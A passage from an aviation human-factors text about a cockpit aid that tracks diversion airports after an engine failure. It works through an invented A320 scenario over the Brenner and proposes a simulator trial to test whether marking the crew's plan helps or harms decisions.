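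An aid that pilots first open in an emergency is unfamiliar when they have the least time to learn it. Regular use on normal flights would solve this and let pilots mark a plan, but it may be hard to achieve. Two professional Black Hawk helicopter pilots who assessed AdaptiveCoPilot thought experienced pilots would not use it on routine flights and saw more value in it for training. Airline pilots are likely to feel the same about a screen that is useful once in a career. To be used regularly, the aid would have to help with something pilots already do. Keeping plan B valid is the obvious candidate, because pilots check the weather at their alternate anyway.

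Crews that use the aid regularly may rely on it to monitor every airport and stop keeping track on their own, which would leave them nothing to compare with the display. Having pilots mark the plan and give the reason might counteract this, since they must think about the airports to do it, but no trial has tested whether it does.

### Six minutes over the Brenner with such an aid

Suppose the A320 has an aid that meets these requirements. The aircraft is at 28,000 feet and flying 6 nautical miles a minute towards Verona when its left engine stops. The crew takes six minutes to deal with the failure, and the aircraft drifts down to 25,000 feet. The timings are invented.

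| Time after the chime | Crew | Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Captain marks Munich as the airport to return to, because of its long runways | Keeps the mark, the reason and the time on the map |
| 0 minutes | First officer holds the aircraft straight, captain reads the engine message | Adds no highlights or messages |
| 1 minute | First officer starts the driftdown, captain makes a short emergency call | Recalculates every airport for one engine |
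| 2 minutes | Both agree that the left engine has failed, and captain moves its thrust lever back | Compares the lever with the engine data, finds that they agree and stays silent |
| 3 to 5 minutes | Captain works through the checklist, first officer watches the flight path | Logs a thunderstorm report from Munich and the loss of the hydraulic pump |
| 6 minutes | Captain completes the checklist | Presents a short list of what has changed |

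If the captain had reached for the right-hand lever at two minutes, the aid would have interrupted with the readings of both engines. The thunderstorm does not justify an interruption, because the aircraft is not about to lose an option it needs.

The list at six minutes contains three airports. The flying times allow for the descent and the turn, as in the earlier three-airport example, but ignore the slower speed near the runway.

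| Airport | When the engine failed | Now | What else has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich (the crew's plan) | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | Thunderstorm at the airport. The crosswind is still 16 knots but now matters more |
| Verona | 17 minutes | 13 minutes | Nothing that affects a landing on one engine |
| Innsbruck | 14 minutes | 13 minutes | The aircraft may not be able to climb out of the valley after a failed approach |

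Munich stopped being quicker to reach than Verona about 40 seconds after the chime. An aid that announced this then would have been accurate but useless, because the pilots were still bringing the aircraft under control. Six minutes after the chime, the information matters because following the old plan to Munich would take eight minutes longer than going to Verona, and the aircraft would arrive in a storm.

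The first officer reads the list aloud as the facts step of FOR-DEC. The captain sees the mark on Munich, remembers the reason for it and can see why that reason no longer holds. Verona looks best, but the aid leaves the decision to the crew. When the crew reaches the hyphen, the captain asks what might be missing and thinks of the other aircraft the storm has kept out of Munich. Some of them may be going to Verona too, so the captain asks the controller how busy Verona is.

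Without the aid, a good crew could reach the same decision by requesting the weather and measuring the distances. The aid would save them perhaps two or three minutes and make them less likely to overlook the storm. This gain is modest for a contained engine failure with plenty of fuel. It would be larger with smoke on board or little fuel, but a crew is also most likely to ignore the screen in those emergencies.

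### A test of whether it works

No published trial has followed crews using such an aid from normal flight through a full checklist to a decision. The diversion experiment came closest. A trial that varied both the length of the disruption and whether the pilots' plan still fitted could show which of these problems an aid helps with.

Two-pilot airline crews would fly a simulator and, in the ordinary briefing before take-off, agree on a place to return to. Every crew would have the same engine failure. The instructor would make the checklist last about two minutes for half the crews and about eight for the others, using an unsuccessful restart or an extra system to secure. Independently of the checklist's length, the plan would either remain good or become unsuitable because of a storm or a closed runway.

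The aircraft normally flies further during a longer checklist, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether the pilot had forgotten information or the information had gone out of date. To separate the two, a controller could keep the aircraft in a holding pattern near the same point before and during the failure. Distances would then hardly change, and any difference between the two-minute and eight-minute checklists would come mainly from memory.

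The crews would have one of three versions of the aid:

- a plain table of airports that opens only after the failure
- the full aid, opening only after the failure
- the full aid from take-off, with the crew's plan marked on it

Comparing the last two would isolate the value of preparation, since the screens after the failure would differ only in the mark. Some flights should have no failure, so that crews do not spend every climb waiting for one. On one flight the aid should leave out something important, as it did with the traffic at Hanover, to test whether crews still think of it.

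The experimenter would measure awareness with SAGAT, just before the failure for some crews and just after the checklist for others. The questions could come from the goals and information needs that Endsley and colleagues drew up with airline pilots. The two main contributors worked for different airlines and approached problems differently but largely agreed on the goals, which makes a scoring scheme easier to defend. The experimenter should hide questions about airports among many others to avoid reminding crews of the plan.

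To tell the four kinds of damage apart, the experimenter would also compare each wrong answer with what was true before the failure.

| Question after the checklist | Answer that reveals the damage | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Which airport had you agreed to return to? | No answer, but the pilot recognizes the plan when shown it | Forgotten |
| Which airport could you reach soonest? | The one that was soonest when the engine failed | Outdated |
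| What would limit a landing there now? | A limit that applies with both engines working | Irrelevant |
| Why has the left generator stopped? | A separate electrical fault | Mistaken |

An aid is meant to spare pilots from remembering everything, so the experimenter should also ask some questions while the screens are on and time the answers, as in the SPAM method.

Crews' choice of airport would show whether the aid does harm. If marking the plan makes crews cling to it, then when the original airport is no longer suitable, crews with the mark will choose it more often than crews without the mark. An aid could improve crews' answers to every question about the plan and still make this mistake more common.

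The experiment would be expensive because it needs many crews. Suppose half the crews without the mark stick to an outdated plan, but only a fifth of those with the mark and its list of changes do. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 percent threshold would take about 39 crews for each version, or 234 pilots for all three. Haslbeck and colleagues put 60 Airbus crews through a simulator exercise, so a large airline or a regulator could compare two versions with 78 crews. A smaller trial could start with awareness scores, which provide more information about each crew than a single yes-or-no decision.
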